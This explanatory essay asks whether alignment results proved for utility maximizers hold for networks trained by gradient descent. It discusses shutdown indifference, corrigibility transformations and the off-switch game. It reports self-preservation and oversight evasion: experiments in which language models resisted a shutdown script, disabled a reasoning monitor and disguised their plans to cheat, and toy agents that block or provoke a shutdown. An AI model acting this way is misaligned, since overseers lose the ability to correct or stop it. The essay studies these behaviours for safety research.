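# Alignment results that assume a utility maximizer, and whether they hold for policies trained by gradient descent

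## The agent in the proofs and the agent that training produces

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Some alignment researchers prove results about simplified agents in simplified environments, for example that an agent will let people switch it off or will not interfere with the mechanism that scores it. They offer these results as steps towards solving the same problems in real systems.

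The agent in many of the proofs is an explicit maximizer. Somebody has written its goal down as a set of numbers, and it uses a model of the world to pick the action that scores best. Other proofs concern a learning algorithm simple enough that mathematicians can prove where it converges. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which are functions with very many numerical parameters. A training program adjusts these parameters by gradient descent, making many small changes, each in the direction that most improves a score. Nobody writes a goal into the parameters. A proof about a maximizer may still hold for a network if the network shares the features that the proof relies on. Small worked examples of each system make those features easier to see.

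### An explicit maximizer

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel, which can arrive on time, late or never. The designer picks a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, in this case 10, 4 and 0. The robot can take a short route or a long one, and its world model gives the probability of each outcome on each route. The robot prefers the route with the higher expected utility.

| Action | On time (10) | Late (4) | Never (0) | Expected utility |
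|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| Long route | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 5.8 |

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The last step is argmax, the operation that returns the option with the largest value. (Plain "max" would return the value, 7.4; argmax returns "short route".)

A designer who dislikes this choice can change it by editing the utility function. If u is the utility of a parcel that never arrives, the short route is worth 7.4 + 0.2u and the long route stays at 5.8. The two tie at u = −8, so the robot takes the short route if u is higher and the long route if u is lower. The designer can work this out without testing the robot. Proposals to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button rely on edits of this sort.

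The calculation is only as accurate as the world model. If the short route actually loses the parcel six times in ten, the robot will still compute 7.4 and take that route.

### A learner that fills in a table

Most problems run over many steps and are usually formalized as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, define a finite MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The reward function gives a number for each action in each state. The discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action,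 and is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

The utility function is part of the robot's own decision procedure. A reward function looks similar but scores behaviour during training, and the trained system may pursue something other than what was rewarded.

For a tabular learner the gap nearly closes. Take a corridor with three cells, A, B and G. Stepping right from B into G pays a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other step pays 0. A tabular learner stores one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s, and all of them start at 0. Q-learning, the best-known method of this type, changes one entry after each step:

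Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and α is the step size. The entry moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best entry in the next state. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, an agent that walks right every time fills in its table like this:

| | Q(A, right) | Q(B, right) |
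|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After episode 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward at G reaches the entry for B first and the entry for A one episode later. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes the same process in value iteration, a related method, as value rippling outwards from a rewarding state until it reaches even distant states. The entries of a Q-learning table provably converge with probability 1 to the optimal values if every state-action pair keeps receiving updates forever and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. In the limit, an agent that picks the action with the highest value in each state therefore follows an optimal policy for the reward function the designer wrote.

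### Changing the policy directly

Q-learning estimates values and derives its behaviour from them. Boyd-Graber's University of Maryland lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, list two alternatives: building a model of the environment and planning with it, or searching directly for a good policy. Policy gradient methods search directly, adjusting a policy's parameters to make rewarded actions more probable. Developers commonly train language models this way.

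The simplest case has a single state, which researchers call a bandit problem. Each action a has a preference θ(a), and the softmax rule turns preferences into probabilities: π(a) is e^θ(a) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. Training raises or lowers each preference according to its effect on the average reward. Mei and colleagues give that effect as

π(a) · ( r(a) − average reward )

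Suppose there are two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, and the policy takes the rewarded one with probability p. The average reward is then p. The preference for the rewarded action rises in proportion to p(1 − p), and the preference for the other falls by the same amount. The factor 1 − p is the difference between the rewarded action's reward and the average. The factor p appears because an action's reward counts only when the policy takes that action.

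With a learning rate of 1, one step from p = 0.5 takes the policy to about 0.62. One step from p = 0.01 takes it only to about 0.0102, even though the rewarded action exceeds the average reward by much more there, and a step from p = 0 leaves the policy unchanged.

Real training estimates the average from samples because it does not have the exact value. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) describes the usual method, which samples an action, observes a reward R, and subtracts a running average b. It then changes the preference for the chosen action in proportion to (R − b)(1 − π) and shifts the other preferences the opposite way. If the policy never samples the rewarded action, every observed reward is 0, and so are the running average and every update, so training cannot reinforce that action. An action with a probability of one in a million has about a 90%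 chance of never appearing in 100,000 samples.

Softmax never assigns an action a probability of exactly zero. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, in a bandit problem, a softmax policy never reaches a point after which it samples only one action, and that it converges to the best action at any learning rate. However, the result guarantees convergence only over an unlimited number of steps, and convergence can be slow. Mei and colleagues show that, even with exact gradients, the bound on the remaining shortfall in expected reward after t steps is proportional to 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the policy gives the best action at any point in training. If c is 0.01, the 1/c² factor multiplies the bound by 10,000.

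The starting point also affects what the policy learns on the way. Mei and colleagues compare two starts for three actions with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The first start gives the actions probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, and the second gives them 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. From the first start, the policy converges quickly. From the second, the formula above gives the second-best action a first step more than four times as large as the best action's, because the policy takes it more often.

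### What shared parameters do

Unlike a neural network, each of these learners keeps a separate number for every state or action. The smallest example that shows the difference has two states and two weights. Each state has two features, and its estimated value is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for both states. The first state has features (1, 0) and the second has (0.8, 0.6).

An update that raises the first state's estimate by d adds d to the first weight. The second state's estimate is 0.8 times the first weight plus 0.6 times the second weight, so it rises by 0.8d even though the learner never visited that state. A table corresponds to giving the two states the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the same update would leave the second state's estimate unchanged.

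Suppose the first state is worth 1 and the second 0, and both weights start at 0. Correcting the first estimate to 1 raises the second to 0.8. Correcting the second back to 0 then lowers the first to 0.36. Repeating these corrections makes both estimates converge to the true values, because two weights are enough for two states. But when a learner has far fewer weights than states, improving some estimates generally makes others worse.

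Function approximation means computing values or action probabilities from shared parameters, so that learning in one state changes behaviour in others. It makes learning possible on large problems. Backgammon has about 10^20 positions, and a program that learned the game with a neural network in the 1990s played well in positions it had never encountered. Function approximation also makes the rule about unsampled actions less exact, because reinforcing an action in one situation can make it more probable in a similar situation where the policy has never tried it. Proofs that track one table entry at a time no longer apply, and the convergence theorems weaken or, for some methods, fail. In a deep network, training also determines the features, so values such as the 0.8 are learned rather than chosen by a designer.

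### Where a goal enters the training of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the training program goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. In supervised fine-tuning, it does the same with examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and a policy gradient method makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader may be a program that checks a sum, or a second network trained on people's ratings. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tests whether reinforcement learning can start earlier, and uses fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as its "gold standard" for comparison.

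The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever larger pretraining to more of the last stage, with large amounts of reinforcement learning on pretrained models, which led to OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, attribute most of the recent gains in reasoning to reinforcement learning, but add that researchers still poorly understand how it changes the parameters.

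Training a language model with reinforcement learning fits the definition of an MDP. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes at the end. But there are too many states to list in a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different texts only ten tokens long.

Developers specify something at every stage of training. In pretraining, it is a target for predictions, which doesn't rank outcomes in the world. In fine-tuning, it is a set of examples, which could fit several different goals. In reinforcement learning, it is a reward function, which comes closest to a written goal. But the reward function is part of the training program and affects the network only through changes to its parameters. Turner argues that reward is therefore the wrong type of thing to count as a utility function, because it strengthens whatever computations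 led to it without specifying to the network which outcomes are good. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of the same process, notes that a model can learn high-reward actions without representing reward. In the extreme case, it would memorize a good action for every training environment.

A reward function can determine a policy's behaviour in training without determining its goal. The alignment group Geodesic illustrates this in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which simulates a policy that mixes three internal patterns. One mostly fails at the task. The other two, labelled aligned and misaligned, succeed equally often in training but behave differently in new situations. The reward function scores only actions, so it does not distinguish between the two successful patterns, and whichever is more common at the start grows relative to the other. Runs with different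 starting mixes look identical throughout training, but only the one that began with more of the aligned pattern behaves well afterwards. The simulation covers only one task, and Geodesic says explicitly that it does not prove that language models behave this way. Whether networks come to pursue reward itself has to be tested by experiment. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an effect of that kind, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce it on the open model Olmo 3.

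### Five assumptions

Proofs about the maximizer and the tabular learner rely on five properties that distinguish these agents from a trained network. A given proof may need only one or two of them.

1. Designers can read the objective, or edit it. The delivery robot's objective is three numbers, and changing one of them has an effect that anybody can calculate. A network's parameters include no entry that somebody wrote as the utility of an outcome.

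2. The agent has correct beliefs, or a correct world model. In some proofs this means the true transition probabilities; in others it means a sound starting estimate of what people want, together with correct reasoning from evidence.

3. The agent maximizes exactly. Argmax picks 7.4 over 7.39 every time. A softmax policy with nearly equal preferences picks each about half the time, and gradient descent may stop well short of the best policy that a network could represent.

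4. Learning converges after unlimited visits to every state. Turner objects that a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so that no sensible agent will explore in the way the theorems require.

5. The agent's preferences are complete and consistent. Completeness means that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Consistency rules out, among other things, cycles such as preferring on time to late, late to never, and never to on time. Writing utilities as ordinary numbers brings in both at once, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

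Researchers know that these assumptions are idealizations. The most obvious reason for making them is that they permit proofs. They turn "the robot will take the long route" into an inequality that researchers can check. Mei and colleagues call the tabular setting "clearly limiting" but study it because it has given the cleanest results so far and because they consider it a necessary first step towards the larger problem. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), which studies what happens when language models learn from text that other models wrote, treats tabular Q-learning as the model for this approach, in which theorists solve an idealized case exactly and regard neural networks as approximations to it.

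A more ambitious reason is that the assumptions may become more accurate as systems grow more capable. Wrong beliefs, missed opportunities and circular preferences all reduce reward, so training that keeps correcting them would seem to push a system towards the ideal agent. Theorems show that an agent whose choices are consistent enough acts as if it had a utility function. In a reply to Turner, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues similarly that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform just trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to select that policy over time. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. On that view, a very capable system might maximize something, but we could not tell what from the reward function.

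Some theorists start from the training process rather than the finished agent. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a formal method for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The method only requires that the trait's frequency can be measured, so the model doesn't need to have a utility function.

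## Making an agent indifferent to its shutdown button by editing its utility function

The delivery robot's designer could change its route by changing one of three numbers. Utility indifference is a proposal to use the same kind of edit for the harder problem of removing an agent's reason to avoid being switched off. An agent that maximizes almost any utility function has such a reason, because it can usually score higher by continuing to run.

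### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They study a shutdown button because it is the simplest kind of correction, and they don't expect anyone to fit literal buttons to real agents.

Their model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which they did and takes a second action. The programmers have a normal utility function, U_N, which is a first attempt at writing down what they want and may contain mistakes. They also have a shutdown utility function, U_S, which scores how well the agent shuts down. They need to combine the two into one function U, so that an agent maximizing U will

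1. shut down if the programmers press the button;
2. not prevent them from pressing it;
3. not press it itself or cause them to press it;
4. build helpers and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise maximize U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose shutting down after a press is worth c, and anything else after a press is worth less. The agent can work normally, or it can give up one unit of normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

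| First action | Chance of a press | U_N if no press | Expected utility, c = 0 | Expected utility, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Block the button | 0.1 | 9 | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Provoke a press | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 18.9 |

With c at 0, the agent blocks the button. With c at 20, it provokes a press, and Soares and colleagues point out that the easiest way to do that may be to cause harm on purpose. The agent works normally only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If blocking the button or provoking a press lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1, that range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. The right value also changes with the agent's prospects. If an agent that starts out indifferent wins the lottery, it then has more to lose from a press.

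### Armstrong's compensation term

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed a correction that moves with the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues adapt it by adding a term f(a) to the shutdown utility, where a is the agent's first action. They choose f so that both branches have the same expected utility:

E[U_N | no press, a] = E[U_S | press, a] + f(a)

Rearranging gives the compensation:

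f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

After a press, f(a) is the same whatever the agent does next, so the agent still picks the second action with the highest U_S and shuts down. Before a press, let p be the chance of one. The expected utility of the first action is

(1 − p) · E[U_N | no press, a] + p · (E[U_S | press, a] + f(a)) = E[U_N | no press, a]

and p has dropped out. In the example with c at 0, the compensation is 10 for working normally and 9 for each of the other actions. The three expected utilities become 10, 9 and 9. With c at 20 the compensation is −10, −11 and −11, and the totals are the same. The agent will no longer pay any cost, however small, to change the chance of a press.

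The same technique can move an agent from one goal to another. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, imagine a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later sells drinks to people who wear them. If the robot maximizes the combined reward from both jobs, it gives everybody a wristband. Its expected reward is then 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. If it instead switches goals between the jobs and receives compensation at the switch, it gains nothing from extra drink sales, so it goes back to giving wristbands only to people who look old enough.

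### Where the compensation fails

Soares and colleagues prove that the compensated agent shuts down when told to, but also show that it has no incentive to preserve that behavior. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery. Software that ignores the shutdown button gives a normal utility of 10, while software that obeys it takes slightly longer to write and gives 9.99. After a press, U_S is −1,000 if the machinery keeps running and 0 if it stops safely. The compensation for software that ignores the button is 10 + 1,000, which cancels the penalty and leaves 10. The agent therefore compares 10 with 9.99 and writes the software that ignores the button, and would do so even if the penalty were a million.

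The LessWrong encyclopedia entry "Utility indifference" traces the flaw to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, which gives the agent more utility for actions that make the shutdown worse. A minus sign there should arouse suspicion in any such formula.

The agent has just as little reason to protect the corrective term itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward, and they suggest shrinking the subtracted part slightly to make the term more stable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder version, which gives the agent only the reward it would expect to receive once it has reached the button. That agent may still avoid the button or turn itself into an agent without one.

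A second defect comes from the condition "no press" in the formula. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then "no press" happens only with heads, so the formula assigns the arm an expected utility of 10, and the agent builds it. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. They think it might be fixed by replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning, which asks what would have happened without the press. They find the machinery problem harder, because compensating the agent for a worse shutdown is central to the method. Their requirements also conflict, because an agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximizer until a press won't use any resources to keep its successors obedient.

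Later work tries to fix this within the same framework. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) constructs a safety layer for utility maximizers and uses proofs and simulations to show that the agents do have an incentive to protect the layer's key elements. The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile universes" but not hostile ones, which may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

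### What the edit would be in a neural network

Armstrong's method requires "access to u and the ability to change it", where u is the agent's utility function. The method can work even if u is too complicated for anyone to understand, as long as the designers can read its output and replace it with a corrected number, and the agent acts on that number.

p cancels only if the expectations are accurate too, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true world model. If the compensation in the button example is too high by 3 for every action, working normally is worth 11.5 and provoking a press is worth 11.7. When manipulation lowers utility by 1, the agent has no incentive to manipulate as long as the error is at most 2.5 in either direction. When manipulation lowers utility by only 0.1, that limit falls to 0.25. A capable agent would presumably find ways to manipulate people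 that sacrifice little utility, so its compensation would need to be more accurate.

A trained network has no utility function u to edit. One substitute is to add the compensation to the reward during training. Suppose a policy has two actions that differ only in whether they block the button, and both now earn the same reward. In the policy gradient formula, each action's reward minus the average is then zero, so training doesn't change the probability of either action. If the policy blocked the button 30% of the time after pretraining, it will still do so after this training. Any penalty for blocking, however small, makes an explicit maximizer stop. A small penalty also makes a trained policy block the button less often, but the change is slow.

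Developers can also edit the text that a language model reads. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told that the instruction took priority over every other. Thorstad, who doubts that shutdown is as hard a problem as many researchers claim, adds that a Google DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. The edit often works, but the same sentence had very different effects on different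 models, and nobody could have calculated the 72% in advance the way the delivery robot's designer could calculate the −8.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, moves the idea into training by changing what the agent is rewarded for. The construction first gives the agent a free way to refuse any shutdown or change of goal, so that every action comes in a refusing and an accepting version. An agent that can refuse for nothing has no reason to spend effort on blocking the request. Training then rewards each action with the value it would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

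reward(action, accept or refuse) = Q(action, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts

Here Q is the expected total reward from taking the action and then pursuing the original goal. The agent is also myopic, with a discount factor of 0, so it maximizes only this immediate reward, and later rewards affect its choices only through Q.

Hudson's example is an agent that must cross a tile which may trigger a shutdown request, and which can first make a detour to a button that disables such requests. With invented values and a bonus of 1, the rewards change like this:

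| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | 11 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 9 | 10 |

The agent's best choice changes from taking the direct route and refusing shutdown to taking the direct route and accepting it. As with Armstrong's compensation, the agent is scored as if the shutdown had not happened. However, Q is the value of refusing the request, not the value given that no request arrives. In the coin example, an agent that refused shutdown would still have tails and a utility of 0, so it gains nothing by building the arm.

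Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible for any "basic" goal, meaning one that places no value on which goal the agent has. Corrigible here means that a guarantee of keeping its goal through every authorized update would never change which actions are best for the agent. Hudson also proves that the transformation does not reduce performance before the first request, assuming that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent holds. Both results concern optimal policies and exact values of Q. Neither rules out blocking updates in a way that leaves the agent no worse off, and Hudson advises building the update channel so that disrupting it always makes the agent worse off.

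Hudson adds a penalty for creating successor agents that are not corrigible. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition of these actions to others and suggests, as a short-term approximation, counting any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

In most real problems nobody can compute Q, so a second output of the network, called a critic, learns to predict it. The critic has to predict what happens when the agent refuses, but training teaches the agent to stop refusing. The critic then gets no new data about refusals, as with any action that a policy no longer samples. Hudson suggests making some refusals take effect during training to keep supplying that data.

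Hudson tested the method on small networks in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles that each triggered a shutdown request with 90% probability, one through an authorized channel and the other through an unauthorized one. Each tile had a button that disabled that tile. Across 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted the authorized shutdown 89% of the time with both tiles active and 92% with only the authorized one active, about as often as the requests arrived. Under each of the four alternatives, the acceptance rate was below 10%. Agents that had no way to refuse learned to press the button that disabled the authorized tile, in 62.5% of runs with both tiles active and about 80% with only that tile active. The tests used the same four starting configurations as training, so they don't show how well the learned behavior carries over to new situations.

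In the second gridworld, agents collected fruit, and picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered a request to change goals. The transformed agents accepted between 95% and 98% of the requests, while ordinary agents accepted about 5%. Agents given a large reward for accepting did so nearly as often where fruit was plentiful (96%) but less often where it was scarce (74%). When fruit was plentiful, agents that could not refuse avoided the supervised fruit almost entirely, picking 0.33 on average compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents. Both experiments support Hudson's reason for leaving agents free to refuse, which is that training can teach an agent to avoid being asked if it cannot refuse.

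Hudson tested language models by prompting them, without any training. Three models received coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, and a prompt that told them to cheat. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. The models had a command that disabled the monitor, and they used it on 73% of problems on average. A prompt describing the transformed goal cut this to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost nothing. But that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop mostly measures whether they follow an explicit instruction. Hudson leaves training a language model on the transformed reward to future work.

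Hudson argues that the method should help even if the resulting policy is "not well described as an agent optimizing a goal", because training always rewards accepting more than refusing and never reinforces giving something up to avoid a request. This argument depends on what training reinforces, so it doesn't require a utility function inside the network. It does require the habit of accepting to carry over to requests, channels and methods of evasion that training never covered, and the theorems don't address that. Hudson also suggests that networks may be myopic by default, developing long-term goals only if training teaches them, but says no claim about changes inside networks can be certain.

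### Nayebi's ranked utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) drops the compensation and gives obedience more weight than the task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities, from most to least weight: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Nayebi presents this as an alternative to a single opaque reward. The agent still maximizes one number, but designers can see its terms and set the weights so that task reward never outweighs safety.

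The setting is a version of the off-switch game, in which an assistant can act, wait for a human's approval or turn itself off. If the task utility lies between −B and B, the weights α1 to α5 must decrease and satisfy three inequalities:

α1 > α3 + α4/2 + B·α5

α3 > α4/2 + B·α5

α4 > (2B/|c|)·α5

where c is the smallest negative value that the term for irreversible effects can take (−1 at the lowest). With B = 1 and c = −0.5, the weights 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 qualify. The proof compares the worst case of waiting with the best case of not waiting. An assistant that waits gets at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if everything else goes wrong. One that acts without approval or turns itself off gets at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. Waiting always wins, by a margin of at least 1. Similar comparisons show that every optimal policy is truthful and avoids irreversible effects, and pursues the task only within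 those limits. The price is an assistant that asks permission for every action. Its obedience also doesn't guarantee a good result: Nayebi gives an example in which an inattentive human approves everything and ends up worse off.

Nayebi then allows for imperfect learning. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned total utility, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the policy falls short of the best achievable expected utility. The probability that the assistant acts without approval, turns itself off, lies or does something irreversible is at most

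C · (ε_ctrl + 4·ε_model)

where C is the sum of the reciprocals of the three safety margins. The weights above give margins of 1, 5 and 0.5, so C is 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 16%. If both are 0.1, it exceeds 100% and rules nothing out.

This bound applies to any policy, however it was trained, so the network doesn't need to contain the five utilities or to plan. But the learned utilities must be accurate on every possible history, because the theorem limits their largest error. The abstract describes learning each one to a small mean-squared error, which is only an average. A network that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in a rare case, and training a policy to score well may lead it to the cases where its score is too high.

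The conditions are stricter over many rounds. Each safety margin must exceed 2·M·γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor on future rewards and M is the largest possible reward in one round. At the discount factor of 0.95 that Hudson used in the gridworlds, this threshold is 38·M, but every margin is below 2·M. Nayebi acknowledges that larger weights alone cannot satisfy the condition at discount factors of one half or more, and proposes clipping the rewards to tighten the bound.

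This design meets the requirement about successors, which the compensation term failed, because the designers hard-wire every new agent to inherit the five utilities unchanged. If an attacker overwrites those utilities, no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, but it is still feasible to check a limited number of steps.

Nayebi reports no experiments and says the main remaining difficulty is learning accurate stand-ins for the five terms. Suggested stand-ins include the probability a language model gives to a stop token (for deference) and a fact-checking score based on retrieved documents (for truthfulness). Nayebi calls learning them a standard machine-learning problem of data coverage and evaluation. It is a large problem, because the guarantee depends on both the stand-ins and the policy being nearly right in deployment, and low training error doesn't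 establish either.

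## An agent that defers because it is unsure what people want

Utility indifference gives an agent no reason to block its shutdown button, but no reason to protect the button either. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed an agent that does have a reason to protect it. The agent maximizes a person's utility, but it starts out unsure what that utility is and learns about it from what the person does. If the person reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the agent was about to make a mistake.

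### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from somebody's behaviour, usually by assuming the behaviour is close to optimal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a two-player game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the human act.

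"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, its average estimate of θ falls to 1/6. Making 90 staples then has an expected value of 75, compared with 50 for making 50 of each, so the robot makes staples.

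Sharing a reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02, and a robot that expected this would then make 90 staples, for a reward of 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, for a reward of 1.00, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a reward of 50. Teaching therefore lowers the reward from the human's step by 0.02 and raises the reward from the robot's step by 4.1.

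Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally knowing only the current state and its distribution over θ. They also show that once the robot has no more chances to learn, its best policy is to act as if θ equalled the mean of that distribution. Uncertainty therefore changes the robot's behavior only while it can still learn about θ, and it can learn from whether a human uses an off switch.

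### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to shutdown. The robot has a plan whose utility for the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once and get U, switch itself off and get 0, or defer by announcing the plan and letting the human either approve it or switch the robot off.

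A rational human approves when U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise, so deferring yields whichever is larger, U or 0. For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least U and also at least 0. Averaging over the robot's beliefs preserves both inequalities, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone, so deferring is never worse. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, however confident it is that the plan is good.

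Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If U = +10 | If U = −10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational human | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability p | 10(1 − p) | −10p | 6 − 10p |

Deferring loses its advantage over acting once p reaches 0.4. At p = 0.5 the human chooses as if by coin toss, and deferring is worth only 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning. A switch that goes off at random gives the robot no information about U, so the robot has no reason to keep it working.

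If the robot is certain that U is +10, deferring is worth 10(1− p), and any chance of human error makes acting better. That can be the right choice, as with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyze a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

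Δ = σ² · s − |μ| · c

Here s is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U, and c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choice depends on U, and the second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. Designers could strengthen the incentive to defer by making the robot less sure than the evidence warrants, but this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary kinds of human irrationality.

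In this model, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information about U might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. If that source revealed U exactly, this strategy would be worth 6 in the example, which is more than 6 − 10p whenever the human makes any mistakes.

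### Wrong beliefs, private information and misleading answers

The proof averages over the robot's own beliefs, so its guarantee holds for the human only to the extent that those beliefs are accurate. Ryan Carey gives a counterexample in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. Both possible values are then greater than 1 (2 or 54), so the robot takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ. It can still infer from a shutdown order that θ is 1, but it then concludes that the risky action is worth 54.

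In 5% of cases, the robot has the faulty reward function and θ is 1, which lowers the expected utility by 2.5. Since the game never yields a utility above 2, no human strategy can make it worth playing. Programming the robot to obey shutdown orders regardless of its beliefs raises the achievable value to 0.9, but this fails if the robot can avoid the place where the orders take effect.

Carey notes that a wrong prior (the robot's starting distribution) would cause the same problem. In the example with +10 and −10, a robot that gives −10 zero probability would treat every press of the switch as a human mistake. Designers want an off switch mainly in case they have made an error somewhere else, so a switch that works only when the prior and the reward function are right has a serious weakness.

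A robot with correct beliefs may still have good reason not to defer if it knows something the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows which of two operating system versions the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code works on. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

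| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

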